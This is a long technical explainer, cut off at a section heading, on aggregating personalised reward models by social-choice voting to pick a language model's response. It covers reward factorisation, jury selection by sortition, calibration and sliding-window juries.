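# Choosing a language model's answer by a vote among personalised reward models

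## What it means to let a jury of reward models choose the answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write many different answers to the same prompt, so there has to be a way to choose which one the user sees. One way is to hold a vote among personalised reward models, which are programs that each predict what one particular person would like. Several of these models rank the answers, and a voting rule combines their rankings to pick a winner. The answers and predictions come from machine learning, while the voting rule comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

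### Sampling, scoring and best-of-N

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and software draws from that distribution. Sixteen draws give sixteen texts, some nearly identical and others different in length, tone or advice. Each text is a candidate response, and the full set that goes to the vote is the slate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which software draws responses independently from a fixed language model and a second model, the reward model, gives each one a numerical score.

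A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Nobody writes its criteria down. Developers show annotators pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit the model to a large collection of such choices. The link between choices and numbers is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the rewards of responses $a$ and $b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

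$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance either way, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out a version in which each comparison adds a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))})$, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. The penalty is close to zero when the model puts $y^+$ far ahead, and it grows the further the model puts $y^-$ ahead.

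The simplest way to choose a response with a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out a weakness in this method, which is that a single response with an extremely high score wins whatever the reason for the score.

In this literature, "voting" can also refer to self-consistency, a common technique for mathematics problems. Each sample counts as a vote for the final answer it reaches, and the system returns the answer with the most votes, without using reward models or human preferences. In the method described here, personalised reward models, which represent people's preferences, vote on the samples.

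### What a pooled reward model hides

Developers normally combine all annotators' comparisons, with no record of who made which choice, and fit one "pooled" reward model to them. This works well enough where people agree, or where they disagree only through carelessness, since errors average out. Where people have heterogeneous preferences, meaning that they want different things because their values or tastes differ, the pooled model still combines those preferences, but how it does so is hidden.

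*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its users which responses they find helpful. Some responses describe the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. Training on their feedback makes the assistant talk less about the grant, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal.

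A divided population and one whose members share a mild preference can produce the same reward model. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and always prefer a response without the grant, while the other 20% always prefer the response with it. If those are the only two responses compared, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the first a lead of about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. The fitted lead is the same if every user picks the first response four times out of five, so the model's output can't distinguish the two populations. Best-of-N ignores even the size of the lead and returns the response without the grant in both cases.

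*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people disagree in this way, using two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Mistakes explained only a minority of these cases. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like the length or complexity of the response, or a prompt open to more than one reading. One pair contains two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The first is a 356-word discussion of factors to consider, the second is a 53-word answer that it depends on the recipient, and people differ over which they would rather read.

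The pooled reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained did not reflect this disagreement. They scored the two responses about as far apart on contested pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. One cause is the common practice of replacing the annotators' labels with the majority's label before training, which removes the dissent from the data. But the result held even for models trained on every individual label.

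A pooled reward model therefore already combines preferences, even if its builders don't think of it that way. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, it ranks responses as a voting rule called the Borda count would. The argument for a jury is that it combines preferences openly. A jury would not necessarily serve the poorer students better. If one juror in five represents them, many voting rules will still select the response without the grant. However, the operator would have a record that a fifth of the jury favoured a different response, and could change the voting rule.

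### The procedure, step by step

1. Sample a slate of $k$ candidate responses from the language model.
2. Assemble a jury of $N$ personalised reward models. Each is a juror and stands for one person, or for one type of person in the population that the system serves.
3. Let every juror score every response, which gives $N \times k$ numbers.
4. Sort each juror's scores from highest to lowest. The resulting order is that juror's ballot, and the ballots of the whole jury form the profile.
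5. Apply a voting rule, a function that takes the profile and returns a winning response.
6. Send the winner to the user.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, calls the steps from the slate to the winner "democratic filtering".

In a made-up example, seven jurors score three replies to the necklace question. Reply A is the long list of factors, B is the short reply that it depends, and C recommends silver and gives one reason. A juror who scores them 2.1, 0.3 and 1.0 ranks them A, C, B. Suppose three jurors rank them that way, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. Under plurality, where the reply with the most first places wins, the user gets A, which has three first places to two each for the others. But four of the seven jurors prefer C to A, and five prefer C to B, so a rule based on head-to-head majorities picks C from the same scores. *Social Choice Should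 Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots over three alternatives in which three well-known rules pick three different winners. Both examples are constructed, and it would take experiments to find out how often real juries split this way.

The same paper compresses the whole procedure into one line:

$$y^* = C\big((\psi(x, f_j, y_i))_{j,i=1}^{N,k}\big)$$

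Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the candidate responses, and $f_j$ is a list of features describing person $j$, with $j$ running from 1 to $N$. The individual preference model $\psi$ takes the prompt, a person's features and a response, and predicts the rating that person would give. $C$ is the voting rule, and $y^*$ is the response that the system returns. In this formula $N$ is the number of jurors, whereas in best-of-N it is the number of responses.

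There is only one $\psi$, so a single neural network can play every juror, with $f_j$ specifying which person to imitate. This $f_j$ may be anything that carries information about a person, such as a paragraph of their opinions or a short list of fitted weights. Because $C$ receives ratings rather than ballots, an ordinal rule, which uses only the order of the ratings, does the sorting of step 4 itself, while a cardinal rule uses the numbers directly.

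### Voting at inference time or during training

Conitzer and colleagues wrote their position paper after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They sketch the formula as a proposal in a single paragraph, after discussing milder changes to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting a pooled reward model and then adjusting the language model until its responses earn high rewards.

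They describe two variants that put the aggregation into this training process, under the name reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In the variant with aggregated rankings, the voters are human beings. Several annotators rank the same responses instead of one, a function merges their rankings into a collective ranking, and the developers fit an ordinary reward model to that. In the variant with evaluator features and aggregated ratings, the voters are simulated. The individual preference model $\psi$ predicts ratings for a large, representative sample of people, a function $W$ merges them into one social rating

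$$\varrho(x, y) = W(\psi(x, f_1, y), \dots, \psi(x, f_N, y))$$

and this number takes the place of the usual reward while the language model trains.

The paper also has an intermediate design, in which a simulated vote picks a winner for each training prompt and the language model learns to imitate the winners. The inference-time proposal drops this learning step. Each time a user sends a prompt, the system holds a vote with a large slate and a large jury and returns the winner directly. $C$ could also select three responses, which the system would present together as typical answers, or it could pick by a weighted lottery.

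Holding the vote at inference time takes more computation per prompt. Thirty jurors scoring sixteen responses must produce 480 scores before the user sees an answer, whereas a model trained on collective feedback generates one response and needs no jury. But the operator can replace the jury or the voting rule without retraining anything.

I think another argument for the late vote is stronger. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model can have every desirable property as an aggregator and the language model trained on it may still lack those properties. When the jury votes on the slate itself, no training comes between the vote and the answer, so the voting rule's guarantees hold for the response the user gets, at least relative to that slate and the jurors' predictions.

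Conitzer and colleagues propose leaving the language model "only pretrained", meaning trained only to continue text from the internet. Later systems did not follow this part of the proposal. Conitzer and colleagues note that such models may write repetitive or harmful text, and if all the responses are poor, the jury can only choose a poor one. The formula does not require a model that is only pretrained, so a jury can just as well choose among responses from a model that has had the usual training after pretraining.

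### Where the method comes from

This line of work began at DeepMind with Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Their system wrote consensus statements for small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. It sampled 16 statements, predicted each member's agreement from that member's written opinion, and returned the statement with the best combined score, without a ranked vote. Conitzer and colleagues cite this work as a model for their simulated decisions, and extend the idea from a handful of known participants to a whole population and to any prompt. In October 2024, many of the same DeepMind researchers presented the Habermas Machine in the journal *Science*, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It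 turns the predicted scores into rankings and picks the winner by the Schulze method, a rule based on head-to-head majorities. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe it as a simulated election. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains, this election reduces 16 statements to one, the machine repeats the process until it has four, and the human participants then rank those four themselves. Freedman, who was also the second author of Conitzer and colleagues' 2024 position paper, removes the human vote, so the jury's winner becomes the output. Freedman also adds a way to recruit new jurors efficiently as a society's values change, though so far only with simulated people.

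### What the vote leaves untouched

Voting at inference time does not change the language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how probable each response is. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) studies a different way of choosing among samples, but it also keeps the model frozen and only draws responses and selects one. If a model writes a harmful response once in twenty draws, it will keep doing so however often the jury rejects it. At that rate, more than half of all slates of sixteen will contain at least one harmful response, and the jury has to vote it down every time. Anyone who runs the same weights without the jury gets the unfiltered draws.

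The jury also cannot choose an answer better than the best candidate it is given. If all the candidates are essentially the same, every selection method does about as well as picking one at random, as *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* reports for open-ended text.

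## How a juror is built and who sits on the jury

In the formula from Conitzer and colleagues, $f_j$ contains all the information a juror has about person $j$. Methods for building jurors differ mainly in what they use as $f_j$, which can be a text about the person, a vector that a neural network computes from the person's past choices, or a short list of weights on reward functions shared by everyone. Whoever runs the system must then decide which jurors vote and when to replace them.

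### Describing the person in words

The most direct method is to put a description of the person into the model's input. Bakker and colleagues did this in their consensus system, using each participant's written opinion. A new participant only has to write a paragraph, and the model needs no further training.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job if the prompt contains a profile of the person and asks which of two responses that person would prefer. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to simulate people from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The profiles included age, religion, country, stated values and what the person wanted from a chatbot.

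A written description leaves out a lot, though. PRISM's participants had also written instructions telling a chatbot how to behave towards them. When a language model followed those instructions, its responses beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a reward model to five of each person's choices, and responses tailored to that model won 76.7% of the time. With ten choices, the rate rose to 80.2%. The judge was a language model playing the participant, so these figures measure the fit to a simulated person.

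The prompt can also contain the person's past choices instead of a profile, but this does not always work. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices by one rater and asked them to predict another of that rater's choices. Both did no better than chance, while a small model fitted to the same ten choices was right about 70% of the time. The raters were simulated and liked or disliked properties such as a response's length or number of adverbs. Someone's political opinions would probably be easier for a language model to work from. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

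Jurors of this kind take a lot of compute to run. The description is part of the input, so the network has to process every response once for each juror. Thirty jurors and sixteen responses require 480 passes through a large model.

### Turning past choices into a vector

Another way to build a juror is to compress what is known about a person into a list of numbers. The simplest list encodes age, country, religion and similar traits. A juror built from it predicts what a typical person with those traits would like, but people who share them can differ a great deal. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to methods that sort users by demographics, personality or writing style.

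Two earlier methods therefore learn the vector from the person's choices. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network takes the pairs of responses a person saw, along with which one they picked from each pair, and outputs a vector. A second network computes a reward from this vector and the response's embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, instead places each person at an "ideal point" in a space of responses, and the reward depends on how far a response is from that point.

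Both methods can share one embedding among all jurors, so they need much less compute than written profiles. But Bose and colleagues found that predictions for new people hardly improved as they supplied more comparisons, because the vectors barely changed. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern with VPL, which scored 78% after five answers and 80% after both ten and twenty.

### A few reward functions that everyone shares

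In the spring of 2025, Bose and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Barreto and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same simpler design. They called it low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), reward factorisation and reward-feature models respectively. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of $K$ basis functions that everyone shares:

$$r_j(x,y) = w_j^\top \phi(x,y) = w_{j1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{jK}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

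One basis function might give high values to concise responses and another to formal ones. The weights $w_j$ measure how much person $j$ cares about each, and they serve as $f_j$.

"Low-rank" refers to a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. A table for 1,000 people and 10,000 responses has ten million entries. If six basis functions account for all of them, 6,000 weights and 60,000 basis values are enough to rebuild the table. Like many recommender systems for films or music, the design assumes that people's tastes vary along a few dimensions.

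Nobody has to choose the basis functions in advance. Training finds the functions and the weights of the training participants together, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. In the version by Bose and colleagues, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\; w_1,\dots,w_N} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|D_j|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_j} \log\left(1 + e^{-w_j^\top\left(\phi_\theta(x,y^+) - \phi_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\right)$$

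where $D_j$ holds person $j$'s comparisons, $y^+$ is the response they chose, $y^-$ is the one they rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the basis functions. The penalty is the one that an ordinary reward model uses, with the weighted sum in place of a single reward. Dividing by $|D_j|$ gives each person the same influence on training, however many comparisons they made. The data must record who made each choice, although an anonymous number for each annotator is enough.

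Bose and colleagues freeze an existing reward model, which turns each response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and learn only a matrix that converts the embedding into $K$ basis values. They choose $K$ between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data. They require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so a person who dislikes formality can't have a negative weight on a "formal" function, and the basis needs a separate function for informality. Freedman drops the restriction on weights and lets one juror put a negative weight on something that another juror values.

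Training the functions and everyone's weights together is less stable than training an ordinary reward model, because many combinations of the two predict the same choices. One can rotate or stretch the basis and adjust the weights to compensate. To reduce this instability, Shenfeld and colleagues started from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table, and penalised large weights. Their results varied much more from run to run without these two measures.

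Because of this freedom, a single basis function need not mean anything a person would recognise. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the main directions of variation in one of their models, and it gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled traits they had built into the data. On PRISM, using more than about six functions helped little when each new person supplied 40 comparisons.

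### What data the shared functions need

Barreto and colleagues worked out how the reliability of a personalised reward model depends on the number of raters $m$ and the number of comparisons per rater $n$. For any one model, the gap between its average error on the training data and its expected error in the whole population is, with probability at least $1-p$, no larger than

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{p}$$

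$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the model's error across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average error from one person to another. More comparisons per rater shrink only the term containing $V_{\text{within}}$. Some uncertainty remains however many questions each rater answers, because the group of raters may not resemble everyone else. Adding raters shrinks the whole expression towards zero.

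For a fixed budget of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater. That suits learning the shared functions, but one comparison per rater is far too few to fit a juror. An operator would therefore benefit from collecting one dataset from many raters to learn the shared functions, and another with more comparisons per person from the people who will serve on the jury. The method by Shenfeld and colleagues also requires many people to judge the same pairs. The original PRISM data have no such overlap, so the team filled it in with simulated judgements.

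Barreto and colleagues also tried refitting only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new person. With ten comparisons, this did no better than the unmodified model. They conclude that features learned without telling raters apart miss the differences between people. Another possible cause is that a whole final layer has too many weights to fit from ten comparisons. Results from Bose and colleagues support this second explanation, since their method also starts from a pooled model's embedding but uses data from many identified people to reduce it to a few dimensions before fitting a new person.

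### Fitting a new person

Once the basis functions exist, adding a juror means estimating $K$ numbers. The new person chooses between pairs of responses, and the fit keeps $\phi$ fixed and solves

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D} \log\left(1 + e^{-w^\top\left(\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\right)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

This is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' basis values. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best weights quickly and reliably. Bose and colleagues use the same formula without the last term and rely instead on their restriction that the weights add up to one.

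Both Freedman and Shenfeld et al. include the last term, a penalty that keeps the weights from growing without limit. Suppose that only one basis function matters, that the two responses in each pair differ by 1 on it, and that a person picks the higher one in all 20 comparisons. A larger weight always makes these choices more probable under the model, so without the penalty no finite weight is best. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Freedman uses, the best weight is about 2.1. The fitted juror then predicts an 89% chance that the person will make the same choice again, which is suitably cautious after 20 answers.

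Choosing questions carefully reduces how many a new person must answer. Shenfeld and colleagues track which combinations of basis functions the earlier questions covered, then ask about the pair whose predicted outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way gave the same performance as more than 40 random ones.

### How accurate the fitted jurors are

The usual test is to hide some of a person's comparisons and count how often the model predicts the choice correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Bose and colleagues ran this test on people whose data had played no part in training the basis functions:

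| New people | Comparisons from each | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 simulated, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| 20 annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| 643 PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The figures for simulated people are higher partly because the task is easier. Each simulated person's preferences come from a private mixture of ten existing reward models, and each comparison pairs their favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. A juror also has to rank the responses in between.

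With real people, the gain over a pooled model varies. On the Reddit data, it was about six points when each training annotator supplied 100 comparisons, but only two to three points with 150, because the pooled model improved more than LoRe did. On PRISM, the gain was ten points with about four comparisons per person. Oddly, so few comparisons helped more than fifty did on Reddit. PRISM's participants, who come from all over the world and chose their own topics, may differ more from one another than people who judge summaries.

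Shenfeld and colleagues tested 84 types of simulated user, each with two preferences, such as for long and formal responses. They report figures of 77%, 83% and 85% after 5, 10 and 20 answers, which their paper calls win rates in one place and a measure of predictive accuracy in another. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters with 13 likes or dislikes each. Their model predicted about 70% of choices after 10 examples and adapted well with 30 or more. These raters never made mistakes, so all the remaining errors were the model's.

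Only Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalised rewards on new responses with live participants. They recruited 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which the system used to fit their weights, and then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalised one. The system produced each personalised response by generating a large pool of rewritten versions and returning the one with the highest fitted reward. This is best-of-N with one person's reward model, or a jury with a single member. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The basis functions came entirely from simulated users, so the result suggests that simulated data can capture some real differences in taste.

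A juror that ordered 71% of pairs correctly, as LoRe did on PRISM, would get about 35 of the 120 pairs in a slate of sixteen responses wrong. The true number is probably lower, because some of the errors counted in the test are mismatches with choices the person might reverse on another day. Still, a ballot based on a handful of comparisons reflects someone's preferences only roughly, especially in the middle of the ranking.

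A ballot records only how a juror ranks the responses, so scores of 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same ranking as scores of 5 and 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises the earlier methods for estimating each person's weights as a single point, with no measure of uncertainty, and for fitting each new person in isolation, which ignores patterns that many users share.

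### Scoring a slate

The weighted sum also lets a jury grow with little extra compute. The basis functions depend on the prompt and the response but not on the juror, so the shared network processes each response only once. Sixteen responses take 16 passes, which produce a table of $K \times 16$ basis values. Multiplying the thirty jurors' $30 \times K$ table of weights by this table gives all 480 scores. With six basis functions, this takes 2,880 multiplications, which is negligible next to one pass through a neural network. Three thousand jurors would still require only 16 passes.

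In her experiments, Freedman uses six moral dimensions from a moral psychology questionnaire instead of learned basis functions: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Proportionality means that people should get what they have earned, and purity means avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 wrote ten responses to the question of whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. Two separate copies of the model then rated every response on each dimension, from -2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), and Freedman averaged the two ratings.

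Three of the ten responses serve as an example. Response 6 rejects equal rights, claiming that heaven set man over woman. Response 8 argues that women earned the vote by working in wartime factories and hospitals, and that Parliament should grant it in orderly steps. Response 3 demands equal rights for women without conditions.

Take two jurors, one with the average weights of Freedman's 16th-century traditionalists and one with those of her 21st-century progressives. The first matrix below has a row for each juror, and the second has a column for each response, in the order 6, 8, 3:

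$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 1.2 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 1.2 & 0.2 & 0 & -0.4 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ -2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & -1.5 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & -1.5 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.2 & 3.1 & -4.0 \\ -3.6 & 2.4 & 5.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The traditionalist's score for response 6, for example, is $0.5 \times 0 + (-1)(-2) + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 1.2 \times 2 + 1.2 \times 1 = 7.2$. More than a quarter of that score comes from multiplying a negative weight on equality by the negative rating of a response that opposes equality.

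Each juror's ballot ranks the responses by score. The traditionalist ranks them 6, 8, 3 and the progressive ranks them 3, 8, 6. The ballots are opposite, but both jurors rank response 8 second and give it a positive score. Whether such a compromise can win depends on the voting rule.

Doubling all of a juror's weights doubles the scores but leaves the ballot unchanged. Under ordinal rules, therefore, only the relative sizes of the weights matter, which is to say the direction of the weight vector. The vector's length does affect the fit, with longer vectors describing people who choose more consistently. The next section covers whether scores are comparable between jurors.

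Freedman set the weights of the two jurors above by hand, but in her experiments she fitted each juror's weights to a simulated person's answers. She drew these people from three centuries, varying their weights at random around averages like those above. Each person answered 20 comparisons on other moral questions, with occasional mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The fitted jurors ordered 91% of response pairs as the true weights did for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so a typical ballot had between four and six in the wrong order. The conditions were favourable because the simulated people's preferences were exact weighted sums of the six dimensions that the jurors used, whereas real people also care about other things.

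### Random, stratified and sortition draws

The pool of possible jurors is usually a sample of people who happened to be available, and its makeup may differ greatly from that of the population the system serves. When jurors take little compute, an operator could let the whole pool vote, but selecting a jury from it gives the operator a chance to correct this difference.

Freedman's juries have 30 members. For a jury from one century, she draws all of them at random from that century's simulated population. Her mixed jury is a stratified sample, with exactly ten members drawn from each century. The choice between random and stratified sampling matters most for minorities. In the previous section's college assistant example, a fifth of the users are poorer students. A random jury of 30 would contain six of them on average, but about one jury in eight would have three or fewer. A stratified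 draw can guarantee six, provided the operator knows which jurors belong to the group and has decided that the group matters.

Citizens' assemblies must also pick a small representative body from unrepresentative volunteers. Their organisers use sortition, a lottery subject to quotas, and one of their algorithms is LEXIMIN. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied it to the people in PRISM. The quotas matched the adult population of the United States on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with a tolerance of 10% around each group's share. Many panels can satisfy such quotas. LEXIMIN sets the probability of each panel so that the person least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. Two people with the same demographic profile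 always get equal chances.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery to choose training data. Their "hard panel" draws one group of 145 people, the largest for which the quotas could be met, and trains the language model only on that group's comparisons. Their "soft panel" keeps everybody's comparisons and weights each person by $\pi_i$, their probability of being selected. If $L_i$ is the average training loss on person $i$'s comparisons and a panel has $q$ members, then the expected loss of the hard panel is

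$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{hard}}] = \frac{1}{q} \sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

which is exactly the loss of the soft panel. They tested both versions on language models with one to eight billion parameters, using a list of 75 principles that a representative American panel had drawn up in an earlier project. The models trained on the hard panel followed these principles best, and those trained on the soft panel did better than models trained on the unweighted data. This held under all six methods that they used to combine the evaluations, and the effect grew with the size of the model.

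That study did not involve voting on a slate of responses, but both versions can be applied to a jury. The operator could draw the jurors by lottery, or keep the whole pool and weight each ballot by $\pi_i$. The two would no longer be equivalent. The identity above holds because a training loss is a sum over people. A Borda total is also a sum over people, so the weighted totals equal the expected totals of a random panel. But the vote returns the response with the highest total, and the response with the highest expected total need not be the one that wins most often across random panels. Under rules that eliminate responses round by round, even the equality between totals does not hold in general.

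Demographic quotas also have gaps. Sana and colleagues set a quota for each attribute separately, so a panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of religious people but almost no young religious people. Their panel also included participants from outside the United States, chosen to match American proportions in age, religion and so on, but someone can fit an American demographic profile without holding American views. If jurors have fitted weights, the operator could stratify more directly, by the weights themselves, so that each cluster of preferences has its proper share. Freedman leaves more principled ways of selecting a jury to future work.

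### Juries from anonymous comparisons

All these methods require data showing which comparisons came from the same person. Many datasets record only how the annotators split on each pair, for instance that three of four preferred the shorter response. One can still build a set of reward models from such data, but no juror then represents an actual person.

The aim in this case is pairwise calibration. For every prompt and every pair of responses, the share of jurors who prefer one response should match the share of people who prefer it. If the jury consists of $N$ reward functions with voting weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ that add up to one, calibration requires

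$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\left[\, r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y') \,\right] = P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if juror $j$ prefers $y$ and as 0 otherwise, and the right-hand side is the share of annotators who prefer $y$. Training pushes the average squared difference between the two sides towards zero. A pooled reward model with one vote can never meet this condition on a contested pair, because its share is always 0 or 1. A calibrated jury keeps the split, so if 20% of the annotators preferred the response about the Pell Grant, 20% of the voting weight does too.

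Calibration can't recover information missing from the data. If the data doesn't identify who made each comparison, a calibrated jury is no better than a pooled model at distinguishing a firm minority of 20% from a population in which everyone wavers, and it treats ordinary inconsistency as a real minority. Repeated comparisons by identified people could make it possible to tell the two apart.

Matching how people split on every pair also doesn't fully determine the jurors' rankings. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C. A jury is perfectly calibrated if half its members rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, but also if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. No juror puts B first in the first jury, and none puts A first in the second. Plurality and instant runoff depend on first places, so they can give different results for the two juries.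 Rules that depend only on head-to-head counts, including Borda, give the same result for both, which is a reason to prefer them if the jury comes from anonymous data.

### Replacing jurors as values change

A jury that represents its population today may not do so in twenty years. Freedman proposes recruiting new jurors at regular intervals and retiring the old ones, while keeping the basis functions fixed. She calls this a sliding-window jury. In each period $M$ new people answer a small set of comparisons, logistic regression fits their weights, and they join the pool. Jurors leave after $\omega$ periods. In the simplest version everyone in the pool votes, so the jury has $N = \omega M$ members.

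She then bounds how far such a jury can be from the current population. Since only the direction of a weight vector affects a ballot, each person becomes a point $u$ on a sphere of radius 1, and a population becomes a distribution of such points. Freedman measures the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein-1 or "earth-mover" distance, $W_1$. If one distribution is a heap of sand and the other is the shape it should have, $W_1$ is the average distance that the sand has to travel under the best plan. She assumes that the population moves by at most $\delta$ from one period to the next. The theorem then states that

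$$W_1(\text{jury},\, \text{population}) \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{u}_j - u_j \rVert}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{W_1(\tilde{\mu},\, \bar{\mu})}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

The estimation term is the average distance between a juror's fitted direction $\hat{u}_j$ and the person's true direction $u_j$. It falls when people answer more comparisons or better-chosen ones. Recruiting more jurors doesn't reduce it, because each new juror's fitted direction has an error of the same typical size.

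Even with perfect estimates, a limited number of people can't reproduce a whole population. The sampling term measures this mismatch as the distance between the jurors' true directions, $\tilde{\mu}$, and the population averaged over the window, $\bar{\mu}$. It shrinks as the jury grows, but slowly if there are many basis functions. Freedman expects a rate of about $N^{-1/(K-1)}$. With six basis functions, halving the term would then take at least 32 times as many jurors.

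Staleness comes from jurors recruited in earlier periods. The newest recruits are up to date, those from the previous period are at most $\delta$ away from the current population, and the oldest are at most $(\omega-1)\delta$ away. The average of $0, \delta, 2\delta, \dots, (\omega-1)\delta$ is $(\omega-1)\delta/2$, so with a window of $\omega = 5$ periods and a drift of $\delta = 0.02$, staleness adds at most 0.04.

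A longer window therefore makes the jury larger but more out of date, and the best length balances the two effects. Suppose, for example, that 30 people join in each period, the drift is 0.02, and the sampling term is exactly $N^{-1/5}$. The sum of sampling and staleness is 0.51 for a window of one period, falls to a minimum of 0.40 at seven, and rises to 0.47 at twenty. With faster drift, the best window would be shorter.

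The theorem follows from the triangle inequality by a short, general argument, and it holds for every jury that the procedure can produce. It limits the distance between two distributions of values, but it doesn't guarantee the winner, because a very small shift in the jury can change the result of a close vote. It also covers only values that the fixed basis functions can express. If people begin to care about something that none of the $K$ functions registers, their true directions in the theorem are still the best approximations within the old basis, so the bound could stay small while the jury misses the change entirely. The operator would eventually have to learn new basis functions, which is the resource-intensive step that the method is meant to postpone. Freedman has not yet run the sliding window in an experiment. Her simulated juries come from whole centuries, and a later section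 covers their voting results.

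## Whether to count the jurors' ranks or their scores

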